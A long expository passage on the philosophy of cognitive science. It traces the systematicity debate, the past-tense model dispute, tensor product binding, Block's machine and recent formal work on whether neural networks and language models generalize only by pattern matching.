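The best-known case for the classical view comes from a philosopher and a psychologist, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They compare knowing a language with memorizing a phrase book. A traveller can learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, and still have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps of this kind. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity and argue that thought has it too:

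1. Whoever can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", and the same goes for countless other pairs of thoughts.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it and not merely allow for it.
3. The explanation is that the two thoughts share their parts. The mind has a representation of John, one of Mary and one of loving, each means the same in both thoughts, and mental processes respond to how the parts fit together.
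4. A connectionist network has no such parts. A unit that stands for "John loves Mary" has no inner structure, whatever label the modeller gives it, and a network can contain that unit without containing one for "Mary loves John".
5. Therefore the mind is not a connectionist network at the level at which it represents the world.

The first premise, systematicity, requires only that abilities come in clusters. This is weaker than the claim linguists had often argued from, that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences. Connectionists rejected that claim because people get lost in sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn think animals' abilities come in clusters too. Otherwise there should be animals that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but can never learn to choose the one in which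 the triangle is larger. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite no experiment, but say they are "prepared to bet" that such animals are rare.

Fodor and Pylyshyn find the same clusters in reasoning. Anyone who infers "John went to the store" from a sentence saying that John and Mary went, and from one saying that John, Mary, Susan and Sally went, also infers it from one saying that John, Mary and Susan went. On the classical view, all three inferences are the same operation, which detaches one part from a list. In the kind of network Fodor and Pylyshyn have in mind, each premise has its own unit and its own connections, so it would not be unusual for a network to draw the inference from two names and from four but not from three.

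The third premise requires the parts to keep their meaning from one thought to the next. Some connectionists disagreed, proposing that the representation of "coffee" varies with its surroundings, so that coffee in a can is represented somewhat differently from coffee in a man. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "slower than" means the same thing in both premises. Similar meanings are not enough unless someone can say what kind of similarity keeps the inference valid. Requiring both relations to be transitive is not sufficient, because "furrier than" is also transitive, and a premise about fur doesn't support a conclusion about speed.

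The second premise is more open to challenge. A connectionist could build only networks that have both units or neither, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this stipulates systematicity without explaining it, since something in nature has to produce only systematic minds. A connectionist could also say that learning produces them. A network that has to handle very many sentences about who loves whom may do better by reusing one code for John than by learning every sentence separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected learning to follow the statistics of experience and leave gaps wherever experience had gaps. Whether it does depends on the particular network and its training, so an argument about networks in general cannot settle the question.

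People may also be less systematic than the first premise suggests. Fodor and Pylyshyn acknowledge that idioms such as "kicked the bucket" are an exception. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, report that people reason less accurately about someone who is north of a painting than about someone who is north of Chicago, although "north of" is the same relation in both. But the first premise is about which thoughts people can have, and someone who makes more mistakes about paintings can still think about someone being north of one.

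### The implementation dilemma

Connectionists can respond by giving their networks structured representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn then say that the network merely implements a classical system, as transistors implement a chess program. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma in which connectionism fails as a theory if it cannot explain systematicity, and offers no alternative to the language of thought if it explains systematicity by building one.

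Fodor and Pylyshyn have "no objection at all" to networks as accounts of how the brain carries out classical operations. They also allow that networks might perform some mental tasks outright, such as statistical inference. So they can accept the machinery claim and perhaps the ingredient claim, but they argue against the full-explanation claim.

The classical view is also compatible with a mind that contains no explicitly stored rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a computer's whole program can be built into its wiring. But a classical machine must explicitly represent the material it works on, such as the structure of the sentence it is interpreting. Showing that a network follows a grammar without storing the grammar therefore does not refute them.

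Some critics reject the dilemma. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, point to many connectionist attempts to build structured representations and conclude that structure cannot be the two sides' main disagreement. *Connectionism and the language of thought* argues that the dilemma and the language-of-thought hypothesis rest on the same misunderstanding.

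Bechtel and Abrahamsen sort the constructive answers into three groups. Some modellers explicitly build rules and symbols into a network, and accept that they are implementing a classical system. Others compress a whole sentence into one pattern of activity. No separate part of the pattern stands for John, but the network can recover John from it when needed. A third group leaves the symbols outside the network, in speech or on paper, as in the long multiplication described by Rumelhart and colleagues. By 1994 several modellers had said they had met the challenge, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether their models did so.

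### The past-tense debate

The two sides argued over a concrete case, the English past tense. Young children first use a few common past forms correctly, such as "came" and "went". Later they say "comed" or "goed", and they can also give "ricked" as the past of an invented verb, "rick". The correct irregular forms return over several years. The usual explanation was that children learn some forms by heart, discover the rule "add -ed", apply it too widely and finally learn the exceptions.

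Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, built a network that goes through similar stages without containing any rule. The network receives a verb as a set of overlapping triples of sounds. "Came", for example, has three triples, which are the start of the word, k and the vowel; k, the vowel and m; and the vowel, m and the end of the word. Each triple switches on some of 460 input units, which respond to combinations of features such as a vowel between two consonants that interrupt the flow of air. Another 460 units represent the past tense in the same way. Training adjusts the connections between the two sets whenever an output unit is wrong.

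Rumelhart and McClelland first trained their network on the ten most common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the list ten times. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. The network had been doing well on "give" and "gave", but after the new verbs were added, forms like "gived" became stronger than the correct ones for about twenty rounds, then slowly faded. The regular verbs had pushed the shared connections towards adding -ed, and the network needed more training to relearn the exceptions on the same connections.

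By the end of training, the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland then tested it on 86 new ones, 72 of them regular. They scored each possible answer by how much of the output it accounted for and counted answers that scored above 0.2. The regular verbs came out as follows:

| Result for new regular verbs | Number of verbs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct form above 0.2 | 48 | |
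| Correct form together with a wrong one | 12 | "mailed" (0.38) and "membled" (0.23) |
| Only wrong forms | 6 | "typted", "stepted" |
| No answer above 0.2 | 6 | jump, pump, soak, warm, trail, glare |

The network also learned some smaller patterns. It produced both "clinged" and "clung" for "cling", which was not in its training data. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child need not find out what the rules are, "nor even that there are rules". They compared the past tense to a honeycomb, whose regular hexagonal cells come from the forces between balls of wax and not from a plan.

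Pinker and Prince's main objection to the network, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), was that nothing in it represents a stem. The rule "add -ed to the stem" applies to any stem, however it sounds, but the network connects particular sounds in the stem to particular sounds in the past tense. It can therefore fail on a verb that has too little in common with the verbs it was trained on. For the same reason, it has no special tendency to keep the stem intact. Copying "mail" into "mailed" is one mapping among many, and reversing the order of the sounds would be another, although no language forms its past tense that way.

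Many languages also form words by repeating a stem, roughly as in "boom-boom". The network can memorize examples, but Pinker and Prince say the concept "Copy the stem" is "unlearnable" for this network because it has no single thing to copy.

The network also treats words that sound alike as the same word. "Ring" and "wring" sound identical, yet their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". In baseball, a batter whose ball is caught has "flied out", not "flown out". Pinker and Prince explain that this verb comes from the noun "fly", as in "fly ball". Nouns have no past tense, so the verb has no irregular form to inherit, and speakers use the regular one even though the word sounds like the verb for what birds do. Speakers follow this pattern without having learned it at school, and a theory based only on sounds cannot explain it.

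Rumelhart and McClelland had defended the network's mistakes by comparing it with children, who gave the regular past tense for only 51% of invented verbs in an earlier experiment. Pinker and Prince reply that such experiments underestimate children, and that children grow into adults who have no trouble producing the past tense of "soak". This is a strong objection to the network as a model of what adults know. The network's famous error, "membled" as the past tense of "mail", is less damaging than its fame suggests. The network scored "mailed" higher, and Rumelhart and McClelland thought additional connections among the output units would remove many such forms.

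Pinker and Prince also asked whether the network's successes depended on its being a network. They sketched a simple learner that uses rules. From "speak" and "spoke" it forms a narrow rule that changes the vowel between p and k. From regular verbs it forms rules that add an ending, and it merges rules that make the same change. A rule gains strength with each verb that fits it. Rules then compete, each scored by multiplying its strength by how closely it matches the verb. In their illustration, the narrow rule for "spoke" has a match of 0.75 and a strength of 1, so it scores 0.75. The regular rule has a match of only 0.2, so it scores 0.4 at strength 2 and 0.8 at strength 4, when the learner begins to say "speaked". A learner with explicit rules can therefore make the same mistake as the network at the same stage, so the mistake is not evidence for either side.

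The timing of the network's mistakes is weak evidence too, because the mistakes begin when Rumelhart and McClelland add 410 mostly regular verbs at once. They concede that this exaggerates how suddenly a child's vocabulary grows. Later modellers tried to do without the jump. Bechtel and Abrahamsen discuss simulations by Plunkett and Marchman in which networks with a hidden layer could lose and recover irregular forms even when the vocabulary stayed the same.

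Connectionists can handle "ring" and "wring" by giving the network information about meaning as well as sound. Pinker and Prince object that this would make the past tense depend on every detail of meaning, whereas the meanings of "ring" and "wring" have nothing to do with their past tenses. Speakers only need to know that they are different words. The objection explains why a classical theorist prefers a label for each word, but it doesn't show that a network could never learn to ignore the irrelevant details.

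Prince and Pinker (1988) answered critics that they had never claimed such networks could not learn the past-tense rule in principle, and that the issue was which theory is true of people. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) credit the original chapter with inspiring 25 years of research on the past tense and on networks more generally. The debate established that this particular network is not how adults know the past tense, but it gives much less reason to think that no pattern learner could explain that knowledge.

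### Variables, models and the language of thought

The missing stem is an example of a missing variable, a placeholder like the x in algebra that can take any value. Gary Marcus, whose criticism of GPT-2 and GPT-3 Alexander answered, made variables central to *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). One of his examples is a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers. Every number in training ends in 0, such as 0010 and 1010. When people see these examples and are then given 1111, they usually answer 1111, but the network answers 1110. Training adjusts the connections to each output unit separately, and the correct output for the last unit was always 0, so what the network learns about copying the other digits does not carry over to the last one.

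Marcus and colleagues also found signs that seven-month-old infants use variables. For two minutes, the infants heard strings of syllables such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", in which the first syllable returns at the end. Afterwards they listened longer to strings with a different pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to strings with the same pattern, such as "wo fe wo". All the test syllables were new, so the infants could not have relied on the particular sounds they had heard. Connectionists responded with networks that showed a similar preference, and the two sides then disagreed about whether those networks implicitly contained variables. Marcus accepts that the brain is a network but claims that it must have some means of operating on variables.

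In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Ullman and colleagues moved the dispute from grammar to knowledge of the world. They contrast recognizing patterns with building models of the world, which people can use to explain, imagine and plan. One of their examples is Frostbite, a video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. The program they discuss practiced for about 924 hours and still played far worse than a person who had practiced for two. They also note that someone who knows how to play can immediately pursue a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or finishing just ahead of a friend, because the same knowledge of how the game works applies to each goal.

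The comparison of practice hours is out of date. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero learned a set of Atari games from about two hours of play each and beat the human benchmark on the median game. It did this by learning a model of each game and planning with it, so the result supports the point about models as much as it weakens the point about practice. Lake and colleagues do not object to neural networks in themselves, and they discuss how networks could acquire models.

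Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum brought the language of thought up to date in *The Best Game in Town* (2023). They describe it by six features that tend to occur together:

- Its representations have separate parts.
- A part keeps its identity whatever role it plays, so that "John" is the same whether John loves or is loved.
- It can apply a predicate such as "loves" to particular things.
- It has logical operators such as "not" and "or".
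- Its representations can enter into many different inferences.
- Its concepts are abstract and not tied to one sense, such as sight.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from outside language. People who have briefly seen several objects can forget an object's colour and still remember its tilt, which suggests that memory stores the two separately rather than as one picture. Infants and some animals seem to reason by exclusion, for example inferring that a toy hidden in one of two cups must be in the second if it is not in the first. The researchers accept that the mind also uses other formats, including images and associations. They therefore reject the claim that all cognition is pattern completion, but they do not deny that much of it is.

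The evidence varies in strength. Separate memory for colour and tilt shows that representations have parts, but not that the parts have a grammar. An animal that finds a toy by exclusion might use "or" and "not", or it might just lower its expectation of finding the toy in the empty cup and raise it for the other. Studdiford and Lupyan's painting and Chicago examples also count against the second feature in everyday reasoning, because what people infer about "north of" depends partly on the place.

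### Tensor product binding

Paul Smolensky, who co-wrote the 1986 chapter on sequential thought, tried to show that a network can have structured representations without becoming a conventional symbol processor. In 1990 he published a method called tensor product binding, which represents a sentence by combining each filler, such as John, with its role, such as the one who loves.

In a small example, each filler and each role is a pair of numbers:

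- John = (1, 0) and Mary = (0, 1)
- agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1)

The agent is the one who loves and the patient is the one who is loved. The example leaves out the verb, which would have its own role. If a network adds only the fillers, "John loves Mary" gives (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and "Mary loves John" also gives (1, 1). If it adds the roles too, both sentences give (2, 2), so the sum shows which people and roles are present but not which person has which role.

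Binding multiplies instead. To bind John to the agent role, the network multiplies each number in John by each number in agent and puts the results in a grid, with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role. John as agent has a 1 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere. Mary as patient has a 1 in the bottom right corner. Adding the two grids gives the sentence:

```
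John loves Mary        Mary loves John

     1  0                   0  1
     0  1                   1  0
```

The two sentences now have different representations, although they are made from the same four codes.

To find who fills a role, the network uses that role as a cue. It multiplies the numbers in each row of the grid by the role's two numbers and adds the products. For "John loves Mary" and the agent role, the top row gives 1×1 + 0×0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0×1 + 1×0 = 0, so the answer is (1, 0), which is John. The same cue applied to "Mary loves John" gives (0, 1), which is Mary. Under the reductive claim, this is pattern completion, because the network is given the role and supplies the missing filler.

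With these codes, each column is in effect a labelled slot, and the grid looks like an ordinary symbolic record. Other codes remove the slots. If agent is (0.6, 0.8) and patient is (0.8, −0.6), then "John loves Mary" becomes:

```
     0.6   0.8
     0.8  -0.6
```

No column now belongs to the agent, but the agent cue still gives 0.6×0.6 + 0.8×0.8 = 1 for the top row and 0.8×0.6 − 0.6×0.8 = 0 for the bottom row, which is John. Retrieval is exact because the two roles don't overlap, meaning that multiplying them number by number and adding the products gives 0. If the roles do overlap, the result includes some of the other filler. With agent as (1, 0) and patient as (0.6, 0.8), the agent cue returns (1, 0.6), which is John mixed with some Mary. A network of this kind can therefore mix up who did what, to a degree that depends on how much the roles overlap.

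The method also gives a network something like Marcus's variables. In the first code, swapping the two columns turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John". A fixed set of connections can make this swap for any filler. If Ann is coded as (0.6, 0.8), the same connections turn "Ann loves John" into "John loves Ann", even if the network has never processed Ann before.

The drawback of this method is the size of its representations. If fillers and roles are lists of 100 numbers each, one level of binding needs a grid of 10,000 numbers. A thought inside a thought, such as "Bill believes that John loves Mary", needs another level, and the grid grows to a million numbers. People also have trouble with deeply nested sentences, but the method alone doesn't show that this growth is the reason.

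### What a network that binds would show

If a network learned this kind of binding from examples, Fodor's side would count that as a victory. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990) that Smolensky's method does not escape the dilemma. In a written sentence, the word "John" is present, and a process can act on it. In the grid with 0.6 and 0.8, "John" is not present and could only be recovered, so Fodor and McLaughlin deny that it can cause anything. If the network did contain real parts, and its processes responded to them, it would have a language of thought. They add that networks need not bind at all. A modeller can build one that represents "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", so the architecture alone does not explain why minds are systematic.

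Smolensky gives his general answer in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), which rejects the idea that networks only show how a brain implements symbols. On this account, the network satisfies many soft constraints, each of which can be outweighed by others. At a higher level, its behaviour can look as if it follows hard rules, but it will typically depart from them because nothing in the system reads and applies them. A symbolic description would then only approximate what the network does, whereas a description of a program is exactly true of the computer that runs it.

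Smolensky called it "far from clear" that networks had enough computational power for high-level thought. In his method, the designer chooses the roles and the operation that binds them. The method shows that a network can hold structured thoughts, but a defender of the reductive claim also needs the network to learn the structure.

Pinker and Prince describe three possible relations between networks and symbols. A network might implement a symbolic theory largely unchanged, or it might replace the theory, leaving rules only as a rough summary. Alternatively, studying networks might lead theorists to adopt symbols and operations they would not otherwise have chosen. Showing that a network has learned to bind doesn't settle which of these relations holds.

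The details of a network's behaviour could show whether a symbolic account fully explains it. If the network binds any filler to any role equally well, a symbolic account predicts everything it does, and the weights explain only how the machinery carries it out. That would support the claim that pattern completion is the machinery of thought and count against the claim that it fully explains thought. If the network instead binds familiar fillers more reliably than strange ones, and people make the same errors, the symbolic account would miss something that the weights explain. Researchers can now make this comparison with real networks, since they have found mechanisms inside language models that resemble symbols, and Studdiford and Lupyan found both abstract and content-sensitive representations in them.

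Even if people and networks made the same errors, that would not be enough to establish the full-explanation claim, because a classical theorist can attribute errors to limited memory or attention, as Fodor and Pylyshyn do for sentences that people find hard to follow. The shared errors would have to be ones that such limits do not predict. A defender of the claim would also have to explain why learning produced reusable parts. Perhaps the world and language are structured so that learners who reuse parts do better, but then that structure is part of the explanation, alongside pattern completion.

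## Whether the claim says anything that could be false

Critics of the reductive claim hold that thought needs rules, variables and structured models. A defender can agree and reply that rules are patterns too, and that the "right representations" are the ones that contain the variables and the structure. This reply works against any objection, which is a reason to distrust it. The emptiness objection is that every computation counts as pattern completion if a defender may choose the representations freely. The reductive claim would then be as true of payroll software as of people, and we would learn nothing from it about how people think.

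### How any computation becomes pattern completion

Turing machines are the clearest example, since they look up every step in a small table as they move along the tape. This table adds 1 to a binary number:

| State | Symbol on the tape | Symbol to write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | none | stop |
| carry | blank | 1 | none | stop |

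The machine starts at the last digit, in the state "carry". If the tape holds 1011, which is eleven, the machine reads a 1, writes a 0 and moves left. It does the same with the next 1. Then it reads a 0, writes a 1 and stops, leaving 1100, which is twelve.

Each row of a Turing machine's instruction table is a stored pattern with five entries. At every step the machine has the first two entries and fills in the other three, so it is completing a pattern. Turing machines can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can, so every computation is a series of pattern completions, including the symbol processing that Fodor and Pylyshyn defended against the connectionists. If both sides' theories of the mind describe pattern completion, no evidence about people can favor the reductive claim over its rival.

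The psychologists Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, give a general recipe for the same trick. They take any rule R and define the dissimilarity D between two inputs like this:

D(x, y) = 0 if R(x) = R(y), and D(x, y) = 1 otherwise.

Suppose we count two inputs as alike exactly when a rule R gives the same output for both. If R sorts whole numbers into primes and non-primes, 7 counts as identical to 13 and completely unlike 8. A system that copies its answer from the most similar past case will then follow R perfectly, but it has to apply R to find out which cases are similar. Matching by similarity can likewise be described as following a rule, because any procedure for computing similarity is itself a rule.

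### What the recoding does

Exclusive-or is a small example of the same problem. It takes two binary digits and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a system has stored three of the four cases and has to work out the fourth from the nearest match:

| Input | Output | Number of 1s | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | even |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | odd |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | odd |
| 11 | ? | 2 | even |

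If the code is the digits themselves, the nearest matches to 11 are 01 and 10, which each differ from it in one place, while 00 differs in two. Both matches have the output 1, but the correct answer is 0. Using the number of 1s as the code also gives the wrong answer, because 2 is closer to 1 than to 0. If the code is parity, 11 has the same code as 00, so the match gives the correct answer.

The parity of two digits, however, is the same as their exclusive-or, with "odd" standing for 1 and "even" for 0. The recoding has therefore already computed the answer, and the match only copies it. With longer strings, it is clearer that matching alone does not compute the answer. Changing any one digit changes a string's parity, so if the system has stored every string except the one in question, all the nearest matches have the wrong answer.

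The three stored cases fit ordinary "or" as well as they fit exclusive-or, so they don't favour parity either. Under "or", the answer to 11 is 1, and matching on the raw digits gives the right answer. Anyone who picks the parity code has already decided which function the system should compute. Hahn and Chater conclude that a measure of similarity devised after the fact explains nothing. Similar rocks make similar splashes when they fall into a pond, so without some restriction the water would count as reasoning by similarity.

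A recoding can still explain something if the system had the code before the problem came up and uses it for many other problems. Smolensky's tensor product binding is a better case than parity because it uses one code for every sentence about who did what to whom, though the designer still has to supply that code. The emptiness objection is therefore strongest against a defender who picks a new code for each task.

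### Block's machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could say at any point in a conversation. As Millière and Buckner describe it in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a large and clever team writes all the replies in advance, and the machine only looks up the right one. Nobody could tell its conversation from an adult's. Most philosophers agree that the machine would not be intelligent, and conclude that intelligence depends partly on how a system arrives at its answers.

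Block's machine completes patterns. The conversation so far is the cue and the stored reply is the missing part. The optimist argues that people and language models do the same kind of thing because both complete patterns. By that reasoning, Block's machine does the same kind of thing as people too. To avoid that conclusion, the optimist needs a narrower notion of pattern completion that includes people but not the machine.

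Nobody could build a machine that converses by looking up every reply, because a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁹⁰ strings of thirty words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro concludes that any real system that passes a demanding conversation test must be doing something more interesting than looking up replies, and applies the argument to language models, which are far smaller than the text they learn from.

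The argument rules out a complete table, but a model could still have memorized a great deal. The largest version of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so it cannot hold all of them word for word. Yet Millière and Buckner point out that neural networks can memorize correct answers to millions of examples with random labels, where there is no principle to learn. They also cite lawsuits that document models reproducing long passages of copyrighted text. They therefore propose treating the claim that a model is a version of Block's machine as a null hypothesis, which researchers should try to refute with evidence.

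*Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) discusses an experiment by Patel and Pavlick that tries to do this. They gave a language model sixty colour codes, each stating amounts of red, green and blue, with the colours' names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they shuffled the names at random. In another condition they rotated the colour space, so that each code had a different name but the relations between the colours stayed the same. The model scored 36%, which memorized pairs cannot explain, because it could hardly have met these pairs in training. The scores are low partly because "wine" counted as wrong for "dark red".

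A defender of look-up tables can say that the look-up is approximate. Yetman illustrates this with a crude translator that sorts English words by the pairs of letters in them. It stores "kitten" as ki, it, tt, te and en, and links these pairs to the French *chaton*. The new word "kitty" shares three of them, so the translator correctly gives *chaton*. Yetman argues that the translator generalizes by comparing the input with stored representations, so approximate look-up is not an alternative to an account in terms of representations.

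The translator also shows how a version of the reductive claim could be false. All three letter pairs in "kite" (ki, it and te) match the stored ones, so the translator would call a kite a kitten. People who know English do not make this mistake. An account that specifies the code and the method of matching predicts particular errors, and psychologists can check whether people make them.

### Predicting tokens as a task and as a mechanism

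People who say that a language model "just predicts the next token" may be describing either its task or its method. Yetman finds this ambiguity in a much-quoted 2021 description of language models as systems that haphazardly stitch together sequences of words from their training data. The description is trivially true of the task, because the models do produce text by combining tokens according to how tokens combine in their training data. If it describes the method, it would mean that the models draw their output from something like a stored table, which experiments can refute.

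The same distinction applies to the unfinished medical note about the bat farmer with a cough. A doctor, a table of word frequencies and Block's machine can all perform the task of filling in the blank, but we can't infer from this how any of them does it.

Millière and Buckner call the corresponding mistake the Redescription Fallacy. A critic redescribes a system in dull terms, such as next-token prediction or linear algebra, and concludes that it cannot have some interesting ability. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a set of hammers striking strings. The conclusion follows only if the critic also shows that such a system cannot have the ability. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) makes the related point that users want jokes or advice and would be unhappy with just any next token.

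Training a model to predict the next token can produce mechanisms that nobody could have worked out from the words "next-token predictor". *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes Anthropic's research into how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. Claude has to compare the number of characters so far in the line with the usual line length. It represents these numbers as positions along twisted curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves.

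Supporters of the reductive claim can commit the Redescription Fallacy as easily as sceptics. Redescribing planning as "completing the pattern from goal to action" only restates the task of planning. *Against LLM Reductionism* recommends dropping such labels, because people mean different things by "just" pattern matching, and arguing about particular abilities instead. Gilestro makes a similar complaint about sceptics who dismiss any success as mimicry and treat whatever a model has learned as contamination, although nobody discounts an expert's knowledge because it came from books. The complaint is fair when no result would change the sceptic's mind, but less fair to sceptics who suspect that the exact test questions were in the training data. Millière and Buckner compare that case to a student who found the answer key online, whose success would not impress anyone.

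### Restricting the notion of a match

Defenders can answer the emptiness objection by narrowing the reductive claim so that it excludes some systems. Hahn and Chater offer one way to do this. In their example, someone meets a new animal that is large, brown and furry, has teeth, and barks. A person with the rule "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" checks whether the animal meets both conditions. A person who relies on similarity looks for the most similar animal in memory and gives the new one the same name.

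The two methods differ in how the match works and in what the person has stored. The rule's conditions must hold strictly, whereas a remembered animal can resemble the new one to a greater or lesser degree. The rule is also more abstract than the animal, because it leaves out size, colour and teeth, while the remembered animal is about as detailed as the new one. These differences give four types of process, and the systems described so far fall into different places:

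| | Strict match | Partial match |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored item is more abstract** | Rule: a row of the Turing machine's table | Prototype: a list of typical features, most of which must be present |
| **Stored item is equally detailed** | Memory bank: Block's machine | Similarity to past cases: a Hopfield network |

A row of the Turing machine's table is a rule in this sense because it must fit exactly and depends on only one symbol on the tape. If "pattern completion" covers only partial matching, neither the Turing machine nor Block's machine completes patterns, and the full-explanation claim could be false of people. It would be false if, for example, adults form the past tense of a new verb by strictly applying "add -ed to the stem" however the verb sounds.

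Hahn and Chater add that the match must involve representations that the system really has. Planets move as Newton's laws predict without representing those laws, whereas motorists stop at red lights because they know the traffic rules. On this view, a machine does not follow a rule of inference that is merely wired into it. Fodor and Pylyshyn count such a machine as classical, so the two sides could agree on every fact about some systems and still disagree about how to classify them.

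"Representation" can become empty as well. Researchers in machine learning often use the word for any state between a network's input and its output. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together enough to make an internal state a representation of some feature:

1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system can use that information.
3. Using it enables the system to behave in ways that depend on the feature and that survive small changes in the circumstances.
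4. The state is one of the causes of that behaviour.

Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and the ink at the factory that printed it, but represents only the streets to a traveller who uses it to find the way. In exclusive-or with random digits, the first digit alone carries no information about the answer, which is 1 half the time whatever that digit is, while a unit that holds the parity carries all of it. To find out whether a network uses such a unit, a researcher can change the unit's value and check whether the answer changes. A defender's claim that a mind has "the right representations" can therefore also be false.

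### A strict definition of pattern matching

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025; not the Chang who proposed a coordination layer) gives the most exact restriction so far. It defines pattern matching much more narrowly than most writers do, as generalization by swapping parts of an input that have behaved alike in the training data.

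Their main example is a two-hop task, in which the answer requires two steps. The input has three tokens, and the answer is f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃). A function f₁ turns the first two tokens into an intermediate result, and f₂ combines this result with the third token. "What is the job of Anna's mother?" has this form, because one step identifies the mother and the other finds her job. The learner gets only the three tokens and the answer. Suppose it has these facts:

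| | Birthplace | Job | Pet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's mother | Lyon | dentist | parrot |
| Ben's aunt | Lyon | dentist | ? |
| Dora's boss | Lyon | ? | ? |

"Anna's mother" and "Ben's aunt" occur with two of the same questions and have the same answer to each. Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts and give the same result in all the contexts they share, so these two are 2-equivalent. The value of k sets how much evidence a learner needs before it swaps one fragment for another. A learner that requires two shared contexts can swap these two and answer that Ben's aunt has a parrot, but one that requires three cannot. A learner that requires only one will also swap in Dora's boss, who may have nothing in common with Anna's mother except being born in Lyon.

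To find everything a learner could reach in this way, Chang and colleagues draw a substitution graph. It has a point for every possible input, including those not in the training data, and a line between any two inputs that differ only by a swap of equivalent fragments. The k-coverage of a training set is the set of inputs connected to a training example by a path of these lines. A path can have several steps. If the training data also includes two other questions that have the same answers for Eva's neighbour and Ben's aunt, the learner can go from Eva's neighbour to Ben's aunt and then to Anna's mother, even if it has never seen the same question about both Eva's neighbour and Anna's mother.

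The k-coverage depends only on the task and the training data, so a researcher can compute it before testing any model. A learner that relies on pattern matching in this sense has no basis for answering outside that coverage. Reliable success there would therefore refute the claim "this model only matches patterns".

Chang and colleagues tested the definition by training networks with GPT-2's architecture from scratch. They filled in the tables for f₁ and f₂ at random, so the networks had no meaning or arithmetic to exploit. With 50 tokens and 5,000 training examples, every test item that combined familiar steps in a new way was already within 1-coverage. But one shared context was not enough in practice. A network trained on 10,000 examples learned to answer items with more shared contexts much sooner, and its accuracy on items with few still lagged after long training. On items that needed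 a step absent from the training data, accuracy stayed at about 2%, the level of guessing, however long training lasted.

### How much data pattern matching needs

Chang and colleagues then proved how many examples a pattern matcher needs for the two-hop task. Let n be the number of tokens. For perfect generalization within the domain, meaning on every new combination of steps that each occurred in training, the learner needs about

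N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

randomly chosen examples, leaving aside logarithmic factors. When k is at least 2, fewer examples are not enough for some two-hop tasks. A rough argument explains the exponent:

1. There are n³ possible inputs, so N random examples include any given input with a probability of about p = N/n³.
2. Two fragments both occur with a given third token with probability p². There are n possible third tokens, so two fragments share about np² contexts on average.
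3. When that average is small, the chance that they share at least k contexts is roughly (np²)ᵏ.
4. There are n² fragments and n possible intermediate results, so each fragment has about n others that lead to the same result. To have at least one partner for a swap, it needs n(np²)ᵏ to be about 1 or more.
5. This requires p to be about n^(−0.5 − 0.5/k), and multiplying by n³ gives the formula.

The exponent is 2 when k is 1 and 2.25 when k is 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. With 100 tokens and k = 2, the formula gives about 32,000 of the million possible inputs.

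To compare this with real networks, Chang and colleagues varied the number of tokens from 50 to 200 and recorded how many examples a network needed to get 99% of new combinations right. The requirement grew as the number of tokens to the power of 2.26 for the two-hop task and 2.58 for a three-hop task, which the theorem does not cover. Doubling the number of tokens therefore multiplied the examples needed by nearly 5 for two hops and by 6 for three. Larger networks did not need noticeably less data. In networks with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the exponent stayed between 2.13 and 2.28 for two hops and between 2.50 and 2.61 for three.

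The results agree with the theorem, but not very precisely. Nobody specified k in advance, so any exponent from 2 to just under 2.5 would have counted as a success. The range of 50 to 200 tokens is also narrow, and Chang and colleagues located each threshold only to within a quarter of its value. That error could shift an exponent by as much as 0.2, more than the difference between k = 2 and k = 3. The result for larger networks is more informative. If these networks generalized in some other way, they should have needed less data, but they did not.

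These results bear on the optimist's inference that scale will remove differences of degree. On these tasks, adding parameters made almost no difference, and improving through more data took a great deal of it. But the networks could learn nothing from the random tables except which fragments are interchangeable. Language and the world have far more structure, so the exponents do not apply directly to a chatbot.

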